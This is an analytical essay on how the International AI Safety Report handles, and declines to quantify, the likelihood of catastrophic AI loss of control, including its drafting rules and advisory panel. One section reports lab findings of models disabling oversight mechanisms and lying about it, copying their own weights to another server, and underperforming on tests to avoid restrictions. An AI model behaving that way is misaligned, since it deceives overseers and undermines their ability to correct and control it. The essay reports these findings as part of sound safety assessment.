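# The International AI Safety Report's choice not to assign probabilities to catastrophic AI risk

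## What the Report is and what a probability of catastrophe would mean

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific review of what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and some thirty governments and several international bodies nominate experts to advise him. The gravest risk in the Report is loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions describe a disagreement among experts about how likely this is and give no probability of their own. No known document records a formal decision to omit one, so "choice" here describes what the editions contain, and any account of the reasons has to draw on the drafting rules,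 participants' remarks and inference.

### The mandate and the editions

The Report began at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where thirty countries agreed to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems at the time. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver the Report, according to the UK government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his site, that the Report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.

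The first edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, six months after the summit and in time for a second one in Seoul. It is usually known as the interim report, and 75 experts contributed to it. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors and came out in January 2025, just ahead of a summit in Paris. The team had stopped work on it on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note at the front, asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments.

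Late in 2025 the team published two shorter Key Updates. In the first, published in October, the team argued that the field was moving too fast for one annual report to keep up, a remark that Transformer recalled in its interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The second, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025), came in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

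The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India (Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. They explained that the Report is most useful where scientific understanding is weakest. As a result, this edition concentrates on the risks with the least countable evidence.

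The UN has a newer, separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The 2026 Report's writers say they narrowed their scope partly to complement the UN panel's work.

### Who writes it and who advises

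The Chair has ultimate responsibility for the Report, and he and the writers share full discretion over its content. The writing team for the 2026 edition had more than 30 members, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers incorporate comments where they think it appropriate.

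The senior advisers are established researchers, including Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who have served since the interim report, and Geoffrey Hinton, who joined for the 2025 edition. Bengio described the original 26 as having a wide diversity of views. He took no input from private companies for the interim report, to avoid conflicts of interest, but by 2026 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

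The Report is international because of its Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating government or body nominates one member. For 2026 the nominators were 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in a post on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The United States had a nominee on the 2024 and 2025 panels but does not appear on the 2026 list. The 2026 edition describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". The Chair and the panel have agreed rules for what happens when a member objects to a draft. A secretariat at the UK's AI Security Institute (until 2025 the AI Safety Institute) and Mila, the Montreal AI research institute with which Bengio has long been associated, organises the work. The UK has promised to keep providing the secretariat until the participating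 countries agree on a permanent home.

Two features of the Report are relevant to its treatment of probabilities. Every edition carries a disclaimer separating its content from the views of the Chair, any individual contributor and any government. The Report also makes no policy recommendations, which Bengio says was "as requested". Its writers set out the evidence and leave governments to weigh the dangers against the downsides of acting on them.

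### General-purpose AI and loss of control

The Report covers general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, but not narrow AI, such as a program that plays chess or ranks search results. General-purpose AI includes chatbots, image generators, and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It also includes models that predict the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt them to many different jobs.

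The Report sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread adoption, and it counts loss of control as a malfunction. In the interim report, loss of control meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even once it was clear that they were causing harm. In the later glossaries, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

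Neither definition includes a catastrophe. The interim report states explicitly that an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic, and gives the example of computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. The probability of a catastrophe from loss of control therefore can't be higher than the probability of loss of control itself, and may be lower. An estimate of either probability needs a date by which the event happens, and an estimate for catastrophe also needs a threshold of harm. Without these, two people who both say "5%" may be making quite different claims.

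### A definition with two parts

In the glossary of the interim report, an AI risk is a combination of two things: the probability that harm occurs through the development or deployment of AI, and the severity of that harm. The 2025 and 2026 glossaries keep both parts. This is the standard definition in safety engineering, and its simplest reading is a multiplication:

risk = probability of the harm × size of the harm

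If a flood has a 2% chance of happening this year and would do $50 million of damage, the risk is $1 million a year. The glossary requires only a "combination", which also allows qualitative methods, such as a grid that runs from "rare" to "frequent" on one side and from "minor" to "severe" on the other. The 2025 and 2026 glossaries likewise allow a risk threshold, the limit beyond which a risk is unacceptable, to be qualitative. But qualitative methods still require a judgment about probability, such as whether an event is "rare" or "frequent".

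The Report describes the severity of loss of control, at least in outline, but gives no probability for it. By its own definition, it names a hazard without stating how large the risk is. This gap matters because, according to Bengio and colleagues, governments started the Report so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

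Part of the difficulty is that "probability" can mean two things. One is a measured frequency, which is how many times something happened out of a known number of cases. The 2026 edition includes many of these. In one competition, for example, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a body of real software, and a sceptic with the same records could repeat the count.

Nobody can count catastrophic losses of control in this way, because none has happened. The 2026 writers, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for one. What remains is subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person believes something will happen. The usual way to make this concrete is a bet. If you put 20% on an event, a ticket that pays $100 should it occur is worth $20 to you. (For a global catastrophe the illustration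 limps, since the winner may not be around to collect.)

Subjective probabilities have to be consistent with each other, and when a forecaster gives many of them, they can be checked against what happens. About one in five of the events to which a good forecaster gives 20% should happen. A forecast of a single unprecedented event can't be checked this way, and if the event doesn't happen, that may be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose Ann gives a catastrophe by 2050 a probability of 1%, Bob gives it 20%, and none has happened by then. Ann gave that outcome 99% and Bob 80%, so an observer who initially trusted them equally should now favour Ann by only about 55 to 45.

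People can also reach very different probabilities of catastrophe through smaller disagreements about each step. The interim report names two questions behind the debate: whether developers will build sufficiently capable AI agents in the medium term, and whether safety techniques and governance will be ready in time to control them. The virus example adds a third, whether a loss of control would then turn into a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe by this route is the product of the probabilities that the agents are built, that the safeguards aren't ready, and that the loss of control becomes a catastrophe, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. In an invented example, Ann's probabilities are 50%, 20% and 10%, which gives 1%, and Bob's are 80%, 50% and 50%, which gives 20%. Bob's result is 20 times Ann's, although his probabilities for the individual steps are only 1.6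 to 5 times hers.

Answers to the second question are also hard to interpret because they depend on what people do. According to the interim report's summary, experts often disagree about the risk because they expect different efforts from society to limit it. Someone who says "1%" may think that AI is fairly harmless, or that it is very dangerous but governments will step in. For a government deciding whether to step in, the useful figure is the probability of catastrophe if it does not.

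### What a number is for

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would with certainty prevent a loss of $1 trillion. Without the measure, the expected loss is the probability *p* times $1 trillion. The measure pays for itself if

*p* × $1 trillion > $1 billion, that is, if *p* > 0.1%.

Ann puts the probability at 1%, so she expects to lose $10 billion without the measure and supports it. Bob puts it at 20%, expects to lose $200 billion, and supports it too. Carol puts it at 0.01%. Her expected loss is $100 million, a tenth of what the measure costs, so she opposes it. Agreeing on a probability would greatly help Bob and Carol settle whether to adopt the measure. Ann and Bob don't need to do so for this decision, because their estimates, though twenty times apart, are both above the 0.1% break-even point.

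The threshold is the cost of the measure divided by the loss that the measure can be expected to prevent. If the $1 billion buys only a 5% reduction in the risk, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 2%, so Bob would still buy the measure but Ann would not. With a $1 trillion loss and a measure that works perfectly, both would buy it for less than $10 billion and refuse it for more than $200 billion. They disagree only about prices in between. This suggests that the missing probability matters least for cheap precautions, such as better testing or incident reporting, and most for expensive ones, such as a long halt to development.

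A larger potential loss can justify a measure just as a higher probability can. If the loss were $100 trillion, even Carol would expect to lose $10 billion, and she would pay for the $1 billion measure. For human extinction, there is no agreed sum to put into the formula, and many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid something irreversible. Agreeing on a probability would therefore remove one source of disagreement about the decision but leave others.

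The example does require some idea of where people stand relative to the threshold, and words convey that poorly. In the UN panel's press release, which Xinhua quotes, Bengio warned that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ann, Bob and Carol could all agree with that statement. The interim report says that some experts find loss of control "implausible", but a reader can't tell whether they mean 1%, which would be a reason to take the $1 billion measure, or 0.01%, which would be a reason to refuse it.

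## What each edition says about likelihood

### Loss of control from 2024 to 2026

The executive summary of Bengio's interim report uses the same word, "debated", to describe the likelihood of four quite different risks: large-scale disruption of the labour market, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A later paragraph adds that experts disagree about how plausible loss of control is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to mitigate. These descriptions don't show how far apart the experts are. They would fit two researchers who put a risk at 1% and 2%, or two who put it at 0.01% and 90%.

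The executive summary of the 2025 edition describes three groups of experts. Some considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, some considered it likely to occur, and some saw it as a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because it would be so severe. The chapter on loss of control repeats the three groups. This is the most informative statement on likelihood in the three editions. It gives a time frame, though a loose one, and it indicates how high the estimates went. In ordinary English, "likely to occur" means a probability above 50%, so expert opinion apparently ranged from near zero to better than even. The report doesn't give the size of each group, which a government would probably want to know. The three might be equal, or the first might make up nine-tenths of the field.

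The same chapter contains the closest thing to the writers' own verdict. They had concluded that the evidence was compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress in AI capabilities. If progress was extremely rapid, they wrote, it was impossible to rule out that AI would develop the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years. Otherwise, they thought this "unlikely". They didn't say how probable extremely rapid progress was, so anyone who wants an overall answer has to supply that probability. They also stressed that a system with these capabilities wouldn't necessarily use them. The 2026 chapter has no counterpart. There Bengio and colleagues say only that it is uncertain when the capabilities might reach dangerous levels.

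They also drop the group of experts who thought loss of control likely to occur, along with the phrase about the next several years. Of the two remaining groups, one still considers loss of control implausible, and the other views it as "sufficiently likely" to merit attention, given its potential severity.

The second of these groups is hard to put numbers on, because "sufficiently likely to merit attention" is a judgment about probability and severity together, like the break-even calculation in the previous section. Ann at 1%, Bob at 20% and someone at 70% all belong in this group, and even Carol, at 0.01%, could belong if she thought the loss big enough. The 2025 edition would have put the person at 70% in a different group from Ann. A reader of only the 2026 edition can finish the chapter without learning that some experts think loss of control is more likely than not.

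The report may have merged the groups because "likely" and "modest likelihood" are hard to tell apart without a scale, and because people in both groups would want governments to take the risk seriously. This is a guess, since its account of what changed since 2025 doesn't mention the merger.

A bigger but less noticeable change is that the 2026 executive summary doesn't mention likelihood in its paragraph on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define the term, state that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, and warn that models have become better at telling tests from real use. In the two previous summaries, the equivalent paragraph included the disagreement among experts about likelihood. A minister who reads only the summary now learns that AI can't yet cause a loss of control and is improving in relevant areas, but has to look in the chapter for how experts rate the chance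 that it eventually will. The writers also caution that including a risk doesn't imply that it is likely or severe.

The 2026 chapter is more detailed in other respects. It reports that experts disagree about severity as well as likelihood, and it explains in one sentence that sceptics think either AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. It also treats the deployment setting as a separate factor from a system's capabilities and tendencies. An expert could therefore think that a dangerous system is quite likely but that loss of control is unlikely, because nobody would give such a system access to anything important.

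Both full editions (Bengio, 2025; Bengio et al., 2026) report, in almost identical sentences, that some experts "give credence" to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The phrase is weak, because anyone who would pay a cent for the ticket in the bet described earlier gives the outcome some credence. A page later, the 2026 edition cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible and four for the view that they aren't, but again doesn't say how many experts hold either view. The executive summaries' paragraphs on loss of control don't mention extinction.

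All these statements also cover less than the term "loss of control" might suggest. The 2025 edition distinguishes an active kind, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from a passive kind, in which people hand over decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or stop checking systems because they trust them. The chapter's detailed discussion of likelihood concerns the active kind. The 2026 edition restricts its whole section to the active kind and discusses similar passive scenarios, in part, under risks to human autonomy. Someone who is very worried because they expect people to give away control gradually, but who doubts that any AI will seize it, would therefore count as a sceptic here.

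### What the systems of the time could do

The report has been much firmer about the abilities of existing systems than about the future. The interim report refers to a "broad consensus" that the general-purpose AI of early 2024 lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. The 2025 edition repeats the phrase in its executive summary, and the chapter adds that experts agree these capabilities were insufficient to create "any meaningful risk" of active loss of control. The 2026 edition states the conclusion directly, without appealing to a consensus.

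The conclusion stayed the same, but the evidence behind it changed quite a lot. The 2025 chapter lists ten capabilities that might, in some combination, let an AI system undermine human control, including deception, persuasion, copying itself and developing other AI systems. The writers reported "modest" advances. OpenAI had run or commissioned tests for all ten on its o1 models, and an outside research organisation found that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple scheming, which means pursuing goals by evading human oversight. The writers called these early capabilities rudimentary.

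A year later, Bengio and colleagues could describe specific behaviour observed in laboratories. After researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Other models wrote in their reasoning that the task might be a test.

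These systems lacked the ability to sustain long tasks. The best ones succeeded half the time on software tasks that would take a person just over two hours, and reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Agents lost track of what they had done, and a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail an entire task. A self-copying system would probably have to rent computing power, and models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks this requires. The International AI Safety Report concluded that loss of control would require several of these capabilities to work together over long periods in the real world, which was beyond the systems it reviewed.

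The conclusion that current systems lack these capabilities rests partly on tests, which Bengio and colleagues warn had become less reliable. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. An evaluator might not be able to tell a model that hides an ability from one that lacks it. Other evidence supports the conclusion. The report found that test results often overstate how useful AI is in practice, and an agent that a pop-up can defeat doesn't seem ready to outwit its operators. The conclusion is probably right for the systems of late 2025, but it won't stay reliable for long, and it doesn't settle how likely the capabilities are to arrive later. By the report's figures, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete had doubled about every seven months, and if this continued, by 2030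 AI would be doing tasks that take people several days.

### Biological and cyber attacks

For biological and cyber attacks, the International AI Safety Report mostly examines whether AI gives attackers "uplift", meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than with, say, only an internet connection. It doesn't group experts by how likely they think a catastrophe is.

The interim report found no strong evidence that existing systems posed a biological weapons risk. The few available studies didn't clearly show that AI made pathogens easier to obtain than the internet did, but the report called future large-scale threats "hard to rule out". The 2025 edition reported that AI-written plans for producing biological weapons were sometimes better than those of human experts with internet access. It also reported that accuracy on questions about releasing such a weapon rose from 15% to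 80% between two OpenAI models released four months apart. It called large-scale risks from near-future models "increasingly hard" to rule out.

The 2026 edition reports that one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Earlier studies of how much AI helps people acquire weapons had found little or no effect, but a newer one found that AI without safeguards substantially helped people with harmless stand-ins for the steps involved. Several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

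In the first edition, the risk was described as hard to rule out, and by the third, companies had tried and failed to rule it out. This change shows that the evidence against the risk had weakened, but it doesn't narrow down the probability much. Ruling out an event means showing that its probability is close to zero, and someone who can't do that might still think it has a 1% chance or a 60% chance.

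The 2026 section on biological and chemical risks gives no probability of an attack or of mass harm. Its percentages are all measured frequencies. Besides the 94%, it cites findings that 23% of the highest-performing AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse and that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. The section identifies the step from demonstrated capabilities to estimates of risk as the main gap in the evidence, and doesn't attempt that step.

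The wording on cyber attacks became firmer more quickly. The 2024 edition found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. The 2025 edition said AI could handle tasks of low and medium complexity. It also said AI was likely to tip the balance towards attackers only if it automated tasks needed for attack but not the matching defences, or if attackers had cutting-edge systems that some defenders lacked. The 2026 edition cited "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups used AI in their operations. One developer had reported that an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. Nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and it was still unclear whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

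Here Bengio and colleagues give their own judgments of likelihood. In a table of recent trends, they judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to sustained high levels of influence operations. They think AI's contribution to the theft of data and credentials was limited and probably secondary to other factors. The table has no key giving the probability range for each term, but readers can still rank the judgments, which they can't do with the 2026 wording on loss of control. All of the judgments are about what caused past trends, and the section gives no probability that a future cyber attack will be catastrophic.

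### The probabilities in the 2026 edition

Some forecasts in the 2026 edition do come with numbers. In his foreword, Bengio presents "more specific scenarios and forecasts" as a novelty of the edition, meant to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes despite the uncertainty. The team had worked with the OECD on scenarios and with the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probability estimates from experts, on forecasts. Most of the results are in the chapter on how AI capabilities may develop by 2030. The main ones are these:

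| Event | Forecasters | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six years of AI progress (as in 2018–2024) fit into two | AI forecasting experts | 20% (median) |
| The same event | Superforecasters | 8% |
| The same event, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | Forecasters in the same study | 18% |
| AI solves 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, by 2027 | Experts | 50% |
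| AI solves 75% of them by 2030 | Experts | 50% |
| Share of US electricity that goes to AI at the end of 2030 | Experts | 7.4% (median scenario) |

The last row is a median forecast of a quantity rather than a probability. It still implies a probability, because the forecaster thinks the true figure is about as likely to be above the median as below it.

The first three rows come from a pilot study and matter most here. Participants forecast whether AI progress in the next few years would be three times as fast as it was between 2018 and 2024. Superforecasters, generalists whom researchers pick for their accurate record on earlier questions, were much more doubtful than the experts. The 18% in the third row is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, because Bengio and colleagues describe it as an increase and the experts started at 20%.

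This is a subjective probability of an unprecedented event, and informed people disagree on it by a factor of two and a half. It isn't obvious how to measure six years of progress, either. The writers still published both groups' figures and said who was in each. For loss of control, they give readers "implausible" and "sufficiently likely" instead of numbers. The omission is therefore selective, since the writers do publish subjective and contested probabilities on other questions. The forecasts in the table cover what AI will be able to do, how fast it will improve and how much power it will use, but not harm.

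Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score than forecasts of catastrophic risk and depend less on how governments respond, which could justify treating the two differently. The difference is one of degree, though, because the forecasters of AI progress still had to guess at investment, energy supply and regulation.

The report also makes some predictions in words. It says that energy shortages will "likely not" prevent developers from scaling up computing power until the end of the decade, that chip production is unlikely to stop the growth of the largest models before 2030 if investment continues, and that general-purpose AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. The last prediction is about society as well as technology, and it has serious consequences. So a general reluctance to make predictions can't explain why the report doesn't say how likely loss of control is.

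The forecasts of AI progress do bear on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues note that the automation of AI research can accelerate loss-of-control scenarios, and Bengio's 2025 edition made the arrival of the necessary capabilities depend on whether progress was extremely rapid. Combining the two gives a rough idea of how far the printed material can take a reader. Write *R* for extremely rapid progress and *C* for the arrival of the necessary capabilities in the next several years. Then

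P(*C*) = P(*C* if *R*) × P(*R*) + P(*C* if not *R*) × P(not *R*).

Suppose that extremely rapid progress would certainly bring the capabilities, that "unlikely" in the 2025 edition means 10%, and that six years of progress in two years counts as extremely rapid. With the experts' 20% for *R*, the formula gives 1 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 28%. With the superforecasters' 8%, it gives 1 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.92, or about 17%. Active loss of control requires the capabilities, so these figures would be upper limits on its probability over the same period.

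This is a toy calculation, and its results shouldn't be quoted. The 2025 edition doesn't define "extremely rapid", the two editions start from different dates, and "unlikely" could just as easily mean 25%. The Report has some material for estimating whether dangerous capabilities will arrive soon, but nothing comparable on whether a system would use them against its operators or whether safeguards would then fail. Without probabilities for those two steps, the calculation gives only an upper bound.

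### Four scenarios without weights

Unlike the forecasts, the OECD's scenarios for 2030 are described in detail and have no probabilities. In the first, progress stalls. AI quickly does tasks that would take people hours, but it remains unreliable and needs a lot of help. In the second, progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant that can handle longer tasks but doesn't learn new skills robustly. In the third, progress remains rapid, and AI works from high-level directions to complete many professional tasks that might take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can pursue broad strategic goals on its own.

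Each scenario has a historical analogue. Passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery flourished, then slowed once researchers had found the antibiotics that were easiest to find. Computing power on chips doubled roughly every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020. These examples show that technologies have followed all four paths, but not which path AI is on.

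Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and report little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely. "Plausible" could describe a scenario with a 5% chance or one with a 60% chance. This broad usage fits poorly with the chapter on loss of control, which uses "implausible" to describe the sceptics' view. If a 5% scenario is plausible, an expert who calls loss of control implausible presumably puts it well below 5%, but the writers never state such a threshold. Without probabilities for the four scenarios, readers may also be tempted to give each a 25% chance, which nothing in the analysis supports.

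The fourth scenario matters most for loss of control because its systems would have the autonomy that the systems of 2025 lacked. The 20% and 8% forecasts are for something similar, a sharp acceleration, and could have served as a rough first estimate of its likelihood, but the report doesn't make the connection. It advises policymakers to make contingency plans for multiple scenarios without saying how much of that effort should go to the fourth.

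## How the drafting rules and government nominees shaped the wording

The report's written rules allowed Bengio to publish a probability, but they also give some support to the idea that phrases like "sufficiently likely" come from drafting by committee. Nominees of some thirty governments comment on each edition before it appears, and wording that all of them can accept will tend to be vaguer than what any one expert would write alone.

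### The rules of February 2024

The drafting rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), dated 1 February 2024, three and a half months before the interim report came out. Under paragraph 8, the most relevant to likelihood, reports should "clearly state where expert consensus exists", acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and present the debate objectively.

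Paragraph 8 makes describing a disagreement the default whenever there is one, and experts plainly disagreed about loss of control. In the conclusion of the interim report, Bengio wrote that experts had no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might occur, and he listed loss of control among them, alongside large-scale unemployment and AI-enabled terrorism. A writer who follows paragraph 8 can report this disagreement without resolving it, because the rule doesn't require writers to judge who is right.

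It doesn't exclude numbers either, and they would often be the better way to comply. Suppose a survey found that a quarter of researchers put the probability of loss of control by 2050 below 1% and another quarter put it above 20%. (These figures are invented.) Printing that result would show where the disagreement lies far more clearly than "experts disagree" does, and it wouldn't commit the Report to anyone's estimate. Numbers would also help explain why experts disagree. If Ann and Bob mostly disagree about whether safeguards will be ready in time, readers could see that from the probabilities they give for each step.

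Two other principles might have discouraged the writers from giving probabilities. Reports are meant to synthesise the scientific literature, and they may cite only high-quality sources, though not all need to be peer-reviewed. The writers could have felt that a probability of their own didn't belong in a synthesis, and that the published ones weren't good enough to cite. But citing a survey is ordinary synthesis, and the rules allow weak evidence to be included if its limitations are acknowledged. The 2026 writers evidently accepted this approach elsewhere, since they took their forecasts of very fast AI progress from a pilot study.

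Paragraph 11 requires neutrality on policy and forbids recommendations. A probability isn't a recommendation, but it can come close to one. In the earlier example of the $1 billion measure, choosing between Ann's figure and Carol's settled the decision. A cautious Chair might therefore prefer to avoid giving probabilities. However, the interim report didn't apply paragraph 11 so strictly. Its conclusion appeals to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for inaction, and infers "an urgent need" to broker consensus and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. That is closer to a policy recommendation than a range of probabilities would have been.

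The document gives the Chair the final say on each report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version". The panel advises him and meets at least twice during the drafting of each report. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. If members object, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus, and if that fails, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees may have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix. No government has a veto, unlike in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

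It isn't clear whether these rules still applied to the 2026 edition. The provisions on the Chair, the panel and disputes cover only the interim report and the January 2025 report that followed, and paragraph 14 calls for a review of the whole document before any further report. The government's web page on Bengio's panel and its rules, last updated in July 2025, records a change to the list of members but none to the rules. It also presents the 2024 document as current, although it already mentions a second edition. The Report has since moved to its own website, where any revised rules would probably appear.

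At the front of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a process similar to the old one, but they don't mention a right to have a differing view printed.

### Consensus without a veto

Seeking consensus can make wording vaguer even when nobody has a veto, because every objection takes time to address. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the press release that introduced the panel in February 2024, said members would engage regularly "to build a broad consensus". In it, Bengio promised that the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the 2023 summit, would "all have a hand in its writing". The rules gave them less than that, since panel members only advise, but the promise suggests that he wanted governments to feel the Report was theirs.

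A toy calculation shows how this could discourage numbers. Suppose that each of the 32 members of the 2024 panel has a 10% chance of objecting to a printed probability of catastrophe, and that they make up their minds independently. The chance that at least one of them objects is

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%.

If each of 32 panel members has only a 1% chance of objecting to the sentence "experts disagree about the likelihood", the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that members object independently, although real panel members talk to each other. Still, a Chair who has to finish a report before a summit will notice that this sentence is much easier to get past the panel than one that states a probability.

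On the other hand, the writers could override an objection with little consequence, because the rules allowed a dissatisfied panel member only to add a note to the Report. The team also seems to have been willing to disappoint people. In The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), an interview with lead writer Stephen Clare and with Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, Casper said that the process deliberately left writers free to reject comments from governments and companies. He recalled that a very prominent AI organisation disliked one paragraph and didn't succeed in getting it changed. He added that writers did have to act on comments from some of the Report's own leaders and advisers, but he didn't make clear whether he meant the panel.

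Clare gave a similar account, saying that he and the other writers have contracts with Mila and that the UK government secretariat is responsible only for delivery. Clare and Casper both have an interest in presenting their work as independent, but their accounts fit the written rules, and Casper's example is at least specific.

The editions are better evidence of the rules' effect. The 2025 edition reported that a group of experts considered loss of control likely, and it gave its own conditional judgment of "unlikely". Both statements went through the panel, so the process could produce fairly pointed language about likelihood. The next year's edition included neither. Unless the rules changed between editions, they can't explain the difference.

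Different people led the drafting of the 2026 edition. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead and Daniel Privitera lead writer for the interim report and the 2025 edition. For 2026, they advised Bengio during planning, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants to the team, while Clare and Carina Prunkl took over as lead writers. New lead writers often restructure a text and merge categories they find hard to tell apart. That would explain the lost wording without any pressure from governments, but it is speculation.

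Bengio does not seem to have planned from the start to avoid judgments either. In his note at the end of the interim report, he wrote that he expected the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling particular studies were, and that he wanted "more nuanced and concise assessments" of the science on particular questions. The verdict in the 2025 edition is consistent with that plan.

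According to the same note, the schedule had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". The team had about six months. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting probabilities from experts, takes time to design and run, so lack of time could well explain why the interim report didn't use it. That explanation is much weaker for the 2026 report, when the team had outside forecasters to work with and used their estimates for other questions.

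The search for consensus probably made "experts disagree" the easiest sentence to write, but it doesn't explain why the 2026 edition includes a contested probability of very fast AI progress and none of loss of control. One would also have to assume that writers or panel members object more to numbers about catastrophe than to numbers about technology, which is quite plausible. If so, the main obstacle to giving a probability is that the subject is catastrophe, and the consensus process only adds to the difficulty.

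### The Irish objection

The interim report ends with a page of "Differing views". Both entries come from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who worked for Science Foundation Ireland, a state agency that funded research. He thought the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but feared readers would get the impression that the outlook for humanity was bleak "no matter what steps are taken". He thought this could undermine the report's effect on policymakers.

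In his second entry, Seoighe asked for more on how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, and on regulation that could reduce the risks. He also wanted the next editions to discuss human rights assessments before deployment, and called their absence a significant omission. The 2026 edition instead has a narrower scope and leaves broader concerns such as human rights to other assessments.

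Neither entry contains a request for a probability or an objection to one. The first is still relevant, because readers who aren't given a probability have to judge the size of a risk from the tone. If the text is gloomy, they will probably lean towards a high estimate.

A pair of probabilities could have met Seoighe's concern directly. For example, the report could have cited an estimate of 10% for loss of control if governments do nothing and 2% if they adopt certain safeguards. (Both figures are again invented.) This would have made clear that the outcome depends on what people do. But if the published estimates had been 50% and 45%, citing them would have confirmed the impression he wanted to avoid. Rewriting the gloomiest passages would also have helped, and might have been easier.

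His objection also shows that at least one nominee considered how policymakers would react to the text as well as whether it was accurate. Someone with this concern might well resist an alarming number, even a well-supported one. But he was only one member commenting on one edition, and although Bengio printed the complaint, he does not appear to have changed the general tone in response.

The other 31 members had no objections printed, but that is weak evidence that they agreed with the text. Some must have agreed, and others may have got the changes they wanted at an earlier stage. The interim report also gives Seoighe's country in brackets after his name, which makes a printed objection look a little like a statement by Ireland. A civil servant with a milder complaint could easily decide that objecting wasn't worth the trouble.

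Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists a section for differing views in its table of contents. This doesn't quite prove that there were no objections, because a footnote would also have satisfied the 2024 rules. In the 2025 edition, the contributors say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about capabilities, risks and ways to reduce them. They don't say who holds which view, so readers can't tell whether, for example, the computer scientists were more worried than the officials.

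### Officials on the panel and the missing American

The panel mixes scientists with people who work for governments. The UK government's list of Bengio's advisers, updated in July 2025, has 31 names and two vacancies. Judging by their job titles, about 17 of the 31 worked for a government or an intergovernmental body. They included France's national coordinator for AI, a director general in a Turkish ministry and a technical adviser to Nigeria's minister for the digital economy. Most of the others were academics or led research institutes. Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano, was chief technology officer of Sony and had already been on the panel in 2024, when Bengio otherwise excluded company representatives.

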